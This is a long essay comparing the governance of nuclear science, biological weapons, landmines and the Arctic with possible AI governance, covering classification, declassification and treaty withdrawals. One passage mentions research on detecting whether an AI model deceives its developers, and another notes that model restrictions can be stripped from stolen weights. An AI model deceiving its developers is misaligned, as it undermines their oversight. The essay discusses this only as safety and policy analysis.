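Between 1953 and 1958, governments divided nuclear science, opening the parts they considered civilian and keeping weapons design secret. Encryption and satellites, by contrast, left the weapons export list as whole products. AI would probably need a division like the nuclear one, because security agencies will keep some of the work, such as breaking into foreign networks, whatever happens to the rest.

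### Secret from the start

In August 1946, the US *Atomic Energy Act* transferred control of nuclear energy from the Army, which had built the bomb in the wartime Manhattan Project, to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. But it kept most of the Army's secrecy. The act defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that sustain a chain reaction), or using that material to generate power. Such data were secret from the moment anyone produced them, and stayed secret unless the commission decided it could safely publish them. Lawyers later called this rule "born secret".

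An earlier version of the bill called for releasing information "with the utmost liberality", according to Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The final act instead prohibited sharing industrial nuclear information with any other country until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked. This shut out even Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. The act also gave the government ownership of all fissionable material and allowed the death penalty for people who passed on restricted data with intent to injure the United States.

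Some of the scientists who built the bomb doubted that so much secrecy was wise. In November 1945 a committee of seven scientists under the physicist Richard Tolman advised the Army on what to release. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, they thought close control might make sense if war was likely within five or ten years, but would weaken the country "disastrously" after perhaps twenty. The new commission kept the committee's declassification policy, and in 1947 its reviewers recommended releasing more than 1,000 of about 1,200 documents. However, the act allowed publication only if it would not "adversely affect" the country's defence. A later director of classification found it hard to conclude this about any information, because almost any scientific fact might help an adversary a little.

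### The failure of international control

In March 1946, State Department advisers led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had proposed a different division of nuclear work, in which an international authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries could do safer work, such as medical research, under licence. The advisers thought that inspectors could not stop governments from cheating if governments owned the dangerous plants.

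Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of the plan to the United Nations that June. He added that violators must face punishment that no Security Council member could veto. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a different plan.

| Issue | American demand | Soviet demand |
|---|---|---|
| Existing bombs | Give them up last, once controls worked | Destroy them within three months of a treaty taking effect |
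| Dangerous plants | International ownership | National ownership |
| Checking | International staff with wide access | National enforcement, with periodic inspections of plants offered in 1947 |
| Punishment | No veto | Veto kept |

The Soviet government would not accept foreign ownership of its nuclear industry or give up its veto, and the American government would not destroy its bombs before controls existed. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended the plan.

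*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews several explanations for the failure, including Cold War tension, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. One of the works it covers concludes that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Fairer terms might still have failed, because Soviet scientists were already building a bomb, which they tested in 1949.

### Atoms for Peace

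By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain both had the bomb, so American secrecy protected much less than it had in 1946. On 8 December that year, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed in his "Atoms for Peace" speech that the nuclear powers give some of their fissionable material to an international agency, which would supply it for electricity, medicine and farming. Unlike Baruch, he did not ask anyone to give up weapons first. This made the proposal easier to accept, but it meant the arms race would continue alongside the civilian programme.

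In 1954 Congress changed the law to let private companies own and run reactors under licence, although the government continued to own the fuel until 1964. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* also let officials share restricted data with other countries in authorized cases. The commission now had to release whatever it could publish "without undue risk", whereas officials had previously had to show that publishing a fact would do no harm at all. The current statute, *42 U.S.C. § 2162*, also requires a continuous review of what can be released.

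In 1955 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and described how their reactors worked. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear energy and check that countries did not use its help to make weapons.

The civilian and military institutions took longer to separate. The Atomic Energy Commission both licensed American power stations and made the country's bombs until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, newly created by Congress, took over the licensing.

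### How fusion research became public

Fusion releases energy by joining light atoms, such as forms of hydrogen, as happens in the sun and in hydrogen bombs. A fusion reactor would have to hold a *plasma*, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from its atoms. Magnetic fields can keep the plasma away from the reactor's walls.

Governments first wanted fusion reactors partly for weapons. Shafranov, Bondarenko and Goncharov (2001), in *On the history of the research into controlled thermonuclear fusion*, report that the physicist Andrei Sakharov designed one that could each day make up to 100 grams of tritium for hydrogen bombs, or about 8 kilograms of uranium-233, which can also fuel a bomb. In March 1951 President Juan Perón of Argentina announced, wrongly, that a physicist working for him had achieved controlled fusion. Within months the Soviet and American governments had approved their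 own programmes. British experiments had already begun in the 1940s.

Secrecy was extreme in the Soviet Union. For a time, physicists called plasma "goo", its temperature "altitude" and the magnetic field a "jet", even in top-secret reports. One leading theorist lost his job because he knew someone who had once emigrated.

The experiments went badly in all three countries. For a long time, Soviet plasmas got no hotter than 30 electronvolts, about 350,000 °C, while Sakharov's design assumed a temperature more than 3,000 times higher. Igor Kurchatov, who ran the Soviet nuclear programme, decided that the research needed to be declassified. He started in 1955 with a large but still secret conference for Soviet scientists from outside his institute.

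In April 1956 Kurchatov accompanied the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to Britain and lectured on fusion to some 300 physicists at Harwell, the centre of British nuclear research. He described the Soviet experiments, including neutron bursts that looked like fusion but that his team could not fully explain. The British learned that Soviet scientists had followed much the same path as their own. *60 years ago*, an article from ITER, the international fusion project in France, adds that some American officials suspected a trick to get naive physicists to give away secrets. Kurchatov's motives remain unclear, but ITER suggests that he thought no country could solve the problem alone and that he enjoyed showing the British how advanced Soviet science was.

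In 1955 the Americans had admitted that they had a fusion programme but had not revealed its findings. In June 1956, the Atomic Energy Commission approved a secret exchange with Britain and asked for further study of declassification (Atomic Energy Commission, 1956). It voted on a policy in September. *Meeting No. 1228* (Atomic Energy Commission, 1956), the minutes, records a proposal to publish the basic science but keep secret any technology important to building a reactor. Commissioner Harold Vance argued that publication would bring in more scientists and improve the chance of a major discovery. He opposed a smaller release because it would not achieve this.

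Lewis Strauss, the chairman, cast the only vote against. He thought the Russians had probably based their uranium enrichment method on a theory the Americans had published in 1945. Willard Libby, another commissioner, cited the same publication as a success because he believed it had improved the American process too. Both could have been right, so they disagreed partly about how much a rival's gain should count against one's own.

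The proposed line between science and technology lasted less than two years. On 30 August 1958 Strauss himself, as head of the American delegation to a second Geneva conference, joined the British in announcing that all their research on controlled fusion was now public. The Soviet Union had also declassified its papers. The IAEA (2008) counts 109 fusion papers from 11 countries at the conference, including 65 American, 14 Soviet and 9 British. The Americans also shipped four working fusion machines to Geneva.

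Ten years later, Soviet scientists reported a plasma of about 10 million degrees in a *tokamak*, a ring-shaped magnetic machine. Many foreigners didn't believe it, so the Soviet team invited British physicists to bring five tons of equipment and measure the temperature themselves. The British confirmed the result in 1969, and laboratories around the world switched to tokamaks.

### Why governments could open it

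The three countries had less to lose by sharing because progress was slow. None had a working reactor for a rival to copy, and each could hope that foreign scientists would solve a problem its own could not. The programmes were also similar enough that no government seemed to be giving away a large lead.

The lack of a near-term military use was probably more important. By 1958 the Soviet Union and the United States could already make hydrogen bombs with material from ordinary nuclear reactors, so they did not need fusion reactors to produce it. Laser fusion research was also slow and aimed partly at generating electricity, but compressing a tiny fuel pellet involves some of the same physics as a hydrogen bomb. The US government kept much of that research secret until the 1990s.

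Governments could open a field even when it was progressing well. They published reactor technology in 1955, when reactors already worked and some were making plutonium for bombs. Commercial and diplomatic competition gave them a reason to share it, though the consequences took longer to appear.

### India's test

In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States provided heavy water to run it. India promised to use both only for peaceful purposes, but IAEA inspectors did not monitor the reactor. India built its own plant to extract plutonium from the used fuel, using chemistry that Western governments had published and training that its scientists had received abroad.

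A reactor of this type makes roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat. CIRUS had a capacity of 40 megawatts, so if it ran for 70 per cent of a year it would make

40 × 365 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 9,200 grams,

or about 9 kilograms. India's first nuclear device, which it tested on 18 May 1974, used around 6 kilograms. The Indian government called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and maintained that it had kept its promise.

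There was some warning before India's 1974 nuclear test. According to the September 1956 minutes, the American commissioners discussed India's efforts to weaken the safeguards in the IAEA's draft statute. After the test, Canada cut off nuclear cooperation with India, and exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their rules.

India might have built a bomb without this help, though probably later. The episode still shows how the two openings differed. Publishing magnetic fusion research gave other countries little they could use in a weapon, while civilian reactors made bomb material, and governments relied on promises and inspectors to keep it out of weapons.

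### One model with two uses

An advanced AI model resembles a uranium enrichment plant more than a fusion experiment. The same plant can enrich uranium to 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235 for power station fuel or to about 90 per cent for a bomb. Similarly, a model that finds flaws in a hospital's software can help an engineer repair them or a thief exploit them.

Inspectors measure the uranium that enters and leaves an enrichment plant. A company that runs a model on its own computers can do something similar by monitoring requests, refusing some and giving vetted users more access. It loses that control if it publishes the weights or someone steals them, because anyone with a copy can remove the restrictions. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training data, which may work for narrow knowledge about pathogens. This is less promising for hacking, which depends on the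 same skill as writing good software.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, borrows from nuclear regulation but does not split models into civilian and military types. Civilian and security agencies would jointly publish a scale of hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. The rules would be public, but security agencies would still help set them.

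Governments could instead divide the knowledge, as the commission proposed in 1956. Quist describes the Manhattan Project's rules for its first public report, which could serve as a model. The report's editors could include a fact only if they judged that it was useful to science or public understanding, and that competent scientists already knew it or could work it out. The fact also had to have no real bearing on making bombs, unless a group of 15 scientists in a good college laboratory could discover it within a year.

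Many AI findings would pass the one-year test because the leading developers are close together. Details of software flaws would still need to be held back to allow time for repairs.

Research on keeping AI systems under human control may be the part of AI safety most like fusion. It is difficult, several countries need it, and a method for detecting whether a model deceives its developers gives a rival no obvious means of attack. The resemblance is imperfect because armies also want AI that follows orders, and the June 2026 memorandum requires the security agencies' systems to be controllable. Published methods could therefore help a rival's army too.

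Sharing the more complex nuclear safety technologies required close technical work and considerable trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information, according to a 2024 study by Jeffrey Ding discussed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Rivals could therefore probably share general methods for testing AI long before they let each other test their best models.

### Rebecca Gibbons and the limits of the analogy

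*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. Gibbons notes that a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and that the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". She thinks earlier critics have neglected three parts of the comparison: who commands the technology, what safety means, and the Manhattan Project itself.

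She compares the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, with the heads of AI companies, who can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. She thinks the comparison is a useful warning about giving one person so much responsibility. But unlike a missile, which does its damage within the hour, a released model does harm later, when people misuse it. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release. AI policy therefore can't rely only on controlling the person who gives the order, because much of the danger depends on what millions of users do afterwards.

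Other critics point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies lead its development, and that software is harder to detect than a nuclear plant. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, worries instead that such analogies are quietly reassuring. People who compare AI with the nuclear arms race know that governments avoided a nuclear war, and may assume that the AI race will end well too.

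These objections are strongest against copying a nuclear policy directly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* argues that a comparison can still be useful when the technologies differ, for example by showing that a policy that worked for one would fail for the other. The failure of the Baruch Plan and India's test are also discouraging precedents.

Much also depends on which part of nuclear history people choose, because the Manhattan Project suggests a secret race and a power station suggests licences and inspections. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reports that a former OpenAI safety lead wants releases to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) describes how American nuclear researchers during the Cold War devised methods of risk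 analysis that engineers still use for dangerous systems. It objects that people now cite an arms race with China to justify abandoning those methods, although they were developed during an arms race.

LaRoche and Panda argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026) that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks, as was true of nuclear weapons. The events of the 1950s partly support them. The 1946 act barred the United States from sharing reactor technology, so Congress had to change the law before the country could carry out the proposals in the Atoms for Peace speech.

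## Biological weapons, landmines and the Arctic: restraint between rivals and its reversal

The United States could free its encryption exports without asking a rival to do the same. Giving up a weapon is riskier because the rival may keep its own. Even so, the United States gave up germ weapons in 1969, and most of the world's governments gave up anti-personnel landmines after 1997. In 1987 the Soviet Union began trying to turn the Arctic from a military front into a place for ordinary cooperation. In all three cases, some of the security treatment later came back, but at very different speeds.

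### Why Nixon gave up germ weapons

By the late 1960s the US Army had anthrax and tularemia bacteria to kill people, three other microbes to make people too ill to fight, and two toxins, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. It stored the weapons in refrigerated bunkers and vans at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas.

The programme was becoming an embarrassment. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an Army test site in Utah after a nerve gas trial, and critics objected to American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. In April 1969 Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, recommended an immediate review of chemical and biological weapons. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, then advised President Richard Nixon to order one, according to the summaries in the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological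 Weapons Convention*.

The review took six months and involved every relevant agency. Officials concluded that germ weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage. Infected soldiers can fight for days before they fall ill, and wind or sunlight can ruin an attack, so commanders could not rely on the results. The United States could also deter or answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

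Officials also worried that an epidemic might reach American troops or neutral countries. The weapons might also spread to other countries, because a poor country could make them far more cheaply than nuclear bombs and might learn how from American research. On 25 November 1969 Nixon cited the "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" of biological weapons. He said the United States would never use them, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defence.

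Germ weapons were judged to have low military value because a country with nuclear weapons did not need them as well, not because they didn't work. Issues in Science and Technology notes that Nixon ended the programme just as 25 years of effort had finally succeeded, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted to keep some offensive capability.

Nixon's treatment of chemical weapons suggests that he was much more willing to give up weapons that were less useful to the armed forces. In his decision memorandum, *United States Policy on Chemical Warfare Program and Bacteriological/Biological Research Program* (1969), he kept lethal chemicals for deterrence and retaliation. He promised not to use them first, but exempted the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using in Vietnam.

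The memorandum also told officials to replace the term "Chemical and Biological Warfare" with "The Biological Research Program". The program itself changed too, and the Army had destroyed its stocks by 1973. In February 1970 Nixon extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that CIA staff had disobeyed the ban by keeping a small supply of shellfish toxin.

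### Fort Detrick and the 1972 convention

The Army had developed the weapons at Fort Detrick in Maryland. In October 1971 Nixon visited the base and announced that cancer researchers would take over many of its laboratories. *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (Byron, 2012), an article for Nixon's foundation, describes the result as the country's premier cancer research facility. Civilian scientists got the buildings and much of the work, but the Army kept a laboratory on the base to study vaccines and other defences, and could always expand its work there again.

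Nixon's decision also helped unblock talks in Geneva. Britain had proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, while the Soviet Union wanted to ban chemical weapons too. In 1971 the Soviet government accepted a separate biological treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans developing, making and keeping biological weapons but allows microbes and toxins for protective or peaceful purposes, so a vaccine laboratory may hold the same bacteria as a weapons laboratory.

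The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments accepted this partly because they had already decided they did not want the weapons and thought a country that cheated would gain little.

In Hansen's terms, the convention was mostly stabilization. It also involved some silencing, because no organization had the job of asking whether members were complying.

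### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that supposedly made civilian medicines. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme, developing weapons from plague, smallpox and anthrax.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident but could not inspect the site. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that Russia had inherited it.

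Some Soviet officials apparently never believed that the Americans had ended their biological weapons programme. Raymond Garthoff, a former US diplomat, later argued that an American deception operation may have added to their doubts by feeding Soviet intelligence false reports of a secret US programme. The United States had destroyed its weapons but gave the Soviet Union no way to check, so Soviet officials could easily dismiss its example.

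The cheating did not lead the United States to make germ weapons again, because its reasons for giving them up did not depend on Soviet honesty and it still had nuclear weapons. The convention can therefore count both as a partial success, as Sears coded it, and as a serious failure of control. Biopreparat also shows the risk of relying on civilian labels. An AI laboratory that reports to a science ministry could do secret military work, just as a medicine factory did.

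### The rejected protocol and the anthrax letters

In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have required them to declare certain laboratories and accept visits. In July 2001 President George W. Bush's administration rejected the draft, arguing that the visits would not catch cheaters and would put biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. Supporters replied that imperfect visits would at least make cheating harder. The United States had secret biodefence work to protect. That September the *New York Times* reported that American agencies had built a model of a Soviet germ bomblet and planned to make a more potent strain of anthrax, which they justified as defensive work.

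Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have still not agreed on how to verify compliance. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system.

Two weeks after the *New York Times* report, someone began posting letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The National Security Archive (2001), which publishes declassified documents, wrote that biological warfare had become "a real, instead of a potential, threat".

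Three weeks after the first death, Bush signed the Patriot Act, which barred some people, including citizens of countries that the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism, from possessing dangerous microbes. A June 2002 law required laboratories that held any of the listed microbes or toxins to register, and had the FBI check everyone with access. Earlier rules had mainly covered shipments between laboratories. Some institutions decided that keeping samples was no longer worth the trouble. Iowa State University destroyed its old anthrax collection in October 2001, with the FBI's agreement.

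The FBI eventually blamed Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's laboratory in Fort Detrick, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academy of Sciences committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attack came from the defensive research that Nixon had kept.

The weapons programme did not come back, and the health and agriculture departments run the new registration system. But the science was now treated as a security matter, as the weapons had been, and university biologists who had never worked for the Army needed security checks.

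### How landmines became a humanitarian question

An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or touches a tripwire. For most of the twentieth century, armies treated mines as a matter for military engineers, who used them to slow attackers or to stop enemy soldiers from clearing anti-tank mines. A 1980 agreement regulated how armies laid mines but did not ban them.

Campaigners against landmines focused on the harm mines did after the soldiers left. A mine laid in 1975 could still take off a leg in 1995, whether a soldier or a farmer stepped on it. Surgeons from the International Committee of the Red Cross had treated many such injuries in Afghanistan and Cambodia. In the 1990s the Red Cross estimated that mines killed or injured about 2,000 people a month, although nobody kept reliable records. In 1992 six organizations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines.

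This changed which experts mattered. Military officers knew most about defending a border, but surgeons and mine-clearers knew more about the victims. Campaigners also appealed to an old rule of war, that weapons must distinguish soldiers from civilians. A government that wanted to keep its mines now had to justify an exception.

The Red Cross challenged the military case for landmines. In 1996 it published *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?*, a study of 26 conflicts by Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier. He found few in which armies had mapped, marked and guarded their minefields as their own doctrine required, and none in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in the outcome. The mines also injured the armies' own troops and slowed them down. Dozens of officers from several countries endorsed his conclusions. That April, 15 retired American commanders, including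 Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War, published a letter supporting a ban. As with encryption, support from insiders made it easier for politicians to act.

The study showed how armies had misused mines more convincingly than it showed that a careful army would never need them. This later mattered to countries that expected to defend a long border against a stronger neighbour.

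### The 1997 treaty and the countries outside it

Governments first tried to strengthen the 1980 agreement, but its members decided by consensus and could agree only on tighter limits. In October 1996 Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, invited countries to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a complete ban. Countries that opposed the ban could stay away but could not block it.

Diplomats adopted the Ottawa landmine treaty in Oslo on 18 September 1997, and it came into force in 1999. According to Ukrinform's *Finland officially withdraws from Ottawa landmine treaty* (2026), more than 160 countries have joined. The treaty bans using, making, storing and transferring anti-personnel mines. Members must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, though they can ask for more time to finish clearance.

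The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out of the landmine treaty. American negotiators had asked for an exception for South Korea, where mines help guard the border with the North, but the other countries at the talks refused. Campaigners got a stronger treaty by accepting that the largest military powers would not be bound by it.

Landmines come closest to what Hansen calls rearticulation, because people came to discuss them in terms of injuries, farming and aid. The change was partial, though, since the treaty did nothing about the hostile neighbours that some countries had wanted mines to defend against. This hardly mattered to Belgium, but Finland, which has a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia, joined only in 2012.

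### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Finland promised in 2012 to destroy its anti-personnel mines by 2016, according to the website of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention. It kept this promise even after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and changed its policy only after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia jointly recommended leaving the landmine treaty. They said security in the region had "fundamentally deteriorated" since their countries ratified it, according to Ukrinform's *Poland, Baltic States pulling from anti-personnel landmines convention*. In April Finland's government announced that it also planned to leave. A withdrawal takes effect six months after the country notifies the UN.

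| Country | Notice to the UN | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | August 2025 | February 2026 |

*Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) describes the withdrawals from the treaty as the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal by a country at war takes effect only when the war ends. In 2025 it said it was suspending the treaty instead, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

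Lehto (2025) reports in *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* that all five governments referred to the increased military danger from Russia. Finland wanted to add mines to its "available means of defence", according to its Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention* (2025). Defense Magazine's *The Baltics Exit the Ottawa Treaty* says that Russia's mining of occupied Ukraine also changed how neighbouring countries judged the risk of disarming alone.

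Russia had never joined the treaty, so it had not cheated, and Finland and the others knew it was not a member when they signed. They had since come to think an invasion more likely and, probably, mines more useful. In 2023 dense Russian minefields that combined anti-tank and anti-personnel mines had helped to stop a Ukrainian offensive. Blagden's study was written before the war and could not take it into account.

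Danger from Russia does not fully explain the withdrawals, because Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty. Mines may be less useful to Norway, whose border is much shorter and lies in the far north, but its government also argued that leaving would weaken the stigma against landmines.

A country might stay in a landmine treaty that it would no longer join. To see why, take some invented numbers. Suppose mines would prevent 1,000 units of harm in an invasion, while the accidents, upkeep and criticism that come with owning them amount to 10 units a year. A country outside the treaty should keep its mines if it puts the yearly chance of invasion above 1 per cent. A member that leaves also has to build factories and loses goodwill. If this adds 100 units, or 10 a year over a decade, the member should leave only if it puts the chance above 2 per cent. Between 1 and 2 per cent,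 a member should therefore stay even though a country outside should not join.

Leaving the convention also has no immediate military effect, because the countries had destroyed their stocks of mines. Lithuania planned to start making mines in early 2026 in cooperation with Finland, according to Brussels Signal (2025). Finland still had to plan how to bring mines back into its forces, according to the foreign ministry's *Finland's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*.

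Finland no longer has a legal duty not to use mines, but it says it will continue to support the treaty's humanitarian goals. Campaigners still use humanitarian language to oppose the withdrawals. Counter-IED Report's *Finland's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect* notes that when Poland left, Julia Głębocka of Amnesty International Poland wrote about what the return of "these indiscriminate weapons" would mean for human rights.

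### Gorbachev's offer in Murmansk

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union based many of its nuclear-armed submarines on the Kola Peninsula, near Norway. *The European Arctic after the Cold War* (Åtland, 2007) describes how security concerns affected almost everything there. Officials treated ordinary people's contacts across the border as a possible threat, closed whole towns to outsiders and refused to allow oil and gas terminals near naval bases.

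On 1 October 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, made six proposals in a speech in Murmansk, the peninsula's largest city. They appear in English in *Let the North of the globe, the Arctic, become a zone of peace* (Gorbachev, 1987):

1. A zone free of nuclear weapons in northern Europe.
2. Limits on naval and air activity in northern seas, with advance notice of large exercises and foreign observers.
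3. Joint development of oil, gas and other resources.
4. A conference to coordinate Arctic research.
5. A common plan to protect the environment.
6. Opening the sea route along Russia's northern coast to foreign ships, if relations improved.

Gorbachev said that the Soviet Union had already unilaterally dismantled its medium-range missile launchers on the Kola Peninsula and restricted exercises near the Scandinavian borders. He said it could also remove ballistic-missile submarines from its Baltic fleet if the countries agreed on a nuclear-free zone. These concessions were limited, since he did not offer to remove the main submarine force, which was in the Northern Fleet.

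The military proposals failed. *"Murmansk Initiatives" by M. Gorbachev and Their Implementation in the Arctic Region* (Panikar, Sokolova and Vilken, 2026) traces the responses through Soviet diplomatic files. Finland and Sweden, then neutral, were the most interested, while NATO's Nordic members and Canada were cautious. The United States in effect rejected the military plans, and a White House spokesman recalled earlier Soviet attempts to limit Western navigation. Arctic countries declined to send observers to a Soviet exercise in the Baltic in 1988. Iceland proposed a conference to prepare for talks on naval cuts, but its allies did not support the proposal.

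The civilian proposals did much better. Scientists founded the International Arctic Science Committee in 1990, though preparations had begun before the speech. Finland proposed an environmental conference, which led to a common strategy in 1991. The Barents Euro-Arctic Council followed in 1993 and the Arctic Council in 1996, with the eight Arctic states as members and seats for Indigenous peoples' organizations. The Arctic Council's founding declaration excluded military security from its work.

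Some Soviet officials were less enthusiastic than Gorbachev. Panikar and colleagues write that the justice ministry feared losing control of the northern sea route if foreign icebreakers used it. The government then adopted new rules to keep control, perhaps using environmental protection as a pretext. Civilian language can therefore also serve a security aim.

### What Åtland's study explains

In a 2008 article, Kristian Åtland of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment applied securitization theory to the speech. According to Panikar and colleagues, he argued that Gorbachev's emphasis on economic, social and environmental security was an important means of achieving military security. The two sides could work together on pollution without first agreeing about submarines, and that work might make the submarines seem less threatening.

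This was the indirect route that Wæver recommended, and in Hansen's terms it was stabilization. The fleets stayed, but governments stopped treating every contact as a military matter. Some disputes went further, to rearticulation. Norway and Russia had argued about their sea border since 1970, and in 2010 they agreed to split the disputed area roughly in half.

It is hard to know how much the civilian cooperation contributed, because the Soviet Union was also running out of money and collapsed four years after the speech. Russia could not have kept up its old level of activity in the north in any case. Panikar and colleagues also think Gorbachev gave away too much. They cite a deal that gave Sweden 75 per cent of a disputed area in the Baltic, and another on the sea border with the United States that Soviet and Russian legislators never ratified.

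In his 2007 report, Åtland called the demilitarization "neither total nor irreversible". He thought military establishments and arms industries might resist it to protect their interests, although the Northern Fleet's commanders had been more flexible than the General Staff in Moscow. He also found that Russia had been secretly planning for a renewed confrontation. In 1998, two years after the Arctic Council was founded, Yeltsin approved a plan to reorganize the forces around the Barents Sea to protect the nuclear submarines and deter a Western attack.

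Hoogensen Gjørv and Hodgson likewise argue in *"Arctic Exceptionalism" or "comprehensive security"?* that the popular picture of an exceptionally peaceful Arctic is too simple. After a Russian expedition planted a flag on the seabed at the North Pole in 2007, the five countries bordering the Arctic Ocean declared at Ilulissat, Greenland, that international law and geology would settle their claims. The Arctic Institute's *Desecuritization as Displacement of Controversy* describes this as an attempt to prevent a security conflict. The declaration reduced the risk of a dispute between states, but only states had made it, and some Indigenous peoples questioned their right to divide the region at all.

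### The breakdown after 2014 and 2022

Norway suspended military cooperation with Russia in 2014, after the annexation of Crimea, and has not resumed it, according to High North News' *The need for confidence-building measures in the North is greater than ever*. Western governments also imposed sanctions and tightened them greatly after the 2022 invasion, according to *Arctic Strategy Deterrence and Détente*. But the Arctic Council kept meeting after the annexation, and in 2017 its eight members signed an agreement to make scientific work across their borders easier.

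This ended on 3 March 2022, a week after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when the other seven members stopped taking part in the council's meetings. They later resumed some projects without Russia, and from 2024 the working groups met online with Russians again. Russia left the Barents Euro-Arctic Council in 2023. Kommersant's *Семь бед, один совет* (2026) reports that much of the Arctic Council's work was still frozen by its thirtieth anniversary in September 2026. Vedomosti's *МИД описал позицию стран НАТО по работе в Арктическом совете с Россией* (2026) reports that the other seven members, all now in NATO, still say they want to preserve the council.

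*The Arctic of the future* (2026), an opinion article in The Barents Observer, discusses the new Arctic strategies of Russia and the European Union. Russia's gives more weight to security and lists threats from NATO, according to Irina Strelnikova, a Russian Arctic specialist. She told the Russian state news agency Sputnik that full dialogue in the Arctic Council was very unlikely to restart soon, and blamed the other countries (*专家：北极理事会框架内目前不大可能开展全面对话* (2026)).

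Cooperation between Norway and Russia lasted best where ending it would quickly hurt both countries. They kept agreeing on cod quotas after 2022, because each would lose fish if the other caught too many. Their 2010 border treaty also remains in force.

### Acting alone, cheating and delay

| | Biological weapons | Landmines | Arctic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest of Hansen's forms | Stabilization, with some silencing | Partial rearticulation | Stabilization, with rearticulation of some border disputes |
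| Who began | The United States, alone | Campaigners, then willing states | The Soviet Union, partly alone |
| What the main rival did | Signed, then cheated | Never joined | Cooperated, then invaded Ukraine |
| What set off the reversal | Anthrax letters | The invasion of Ukraine | Crimea, then the invasion of Ukraine |
| How quickly it followed | Weeks for the first new controls | Nearly four years | Weeks for military ties in 2014, a week for the council in 2022 |
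| What still holds | The ban on weapons | The treaty, for most members | The border treaty and fishing quotas |

One side could begin alone when it expected to lose little even if the other side did nothing. Nixon still had nuclear weapons when he renounced biological ones, and Gorbachev gave up launchers that he was about to trade away in the 1987 missile treaty. Neither gave up the forces he relied on most. The closest match in AI may be a model's knowledge of how to make a pathogen. The United States has renounced biological weapons, so it loses little if developers remove that knowledge, whatever Chinese developers do. Hacking skill is different because the NSA would want to keep it.

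Cheating did less to end restraint than one might expect. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on a huge scale, but the United States stayed in it. The landmine withdrawals and the freeze in Arctic cooperation followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which neither arrangement covered. An AI agreement could therefore fail because of an outside crisis, such as one over Taiwan, even if inspectors found that everyone was complying. But the discovery of cheating might do more harm to an AI agreement, because cheating on advanced AI could give a country a large advantage.

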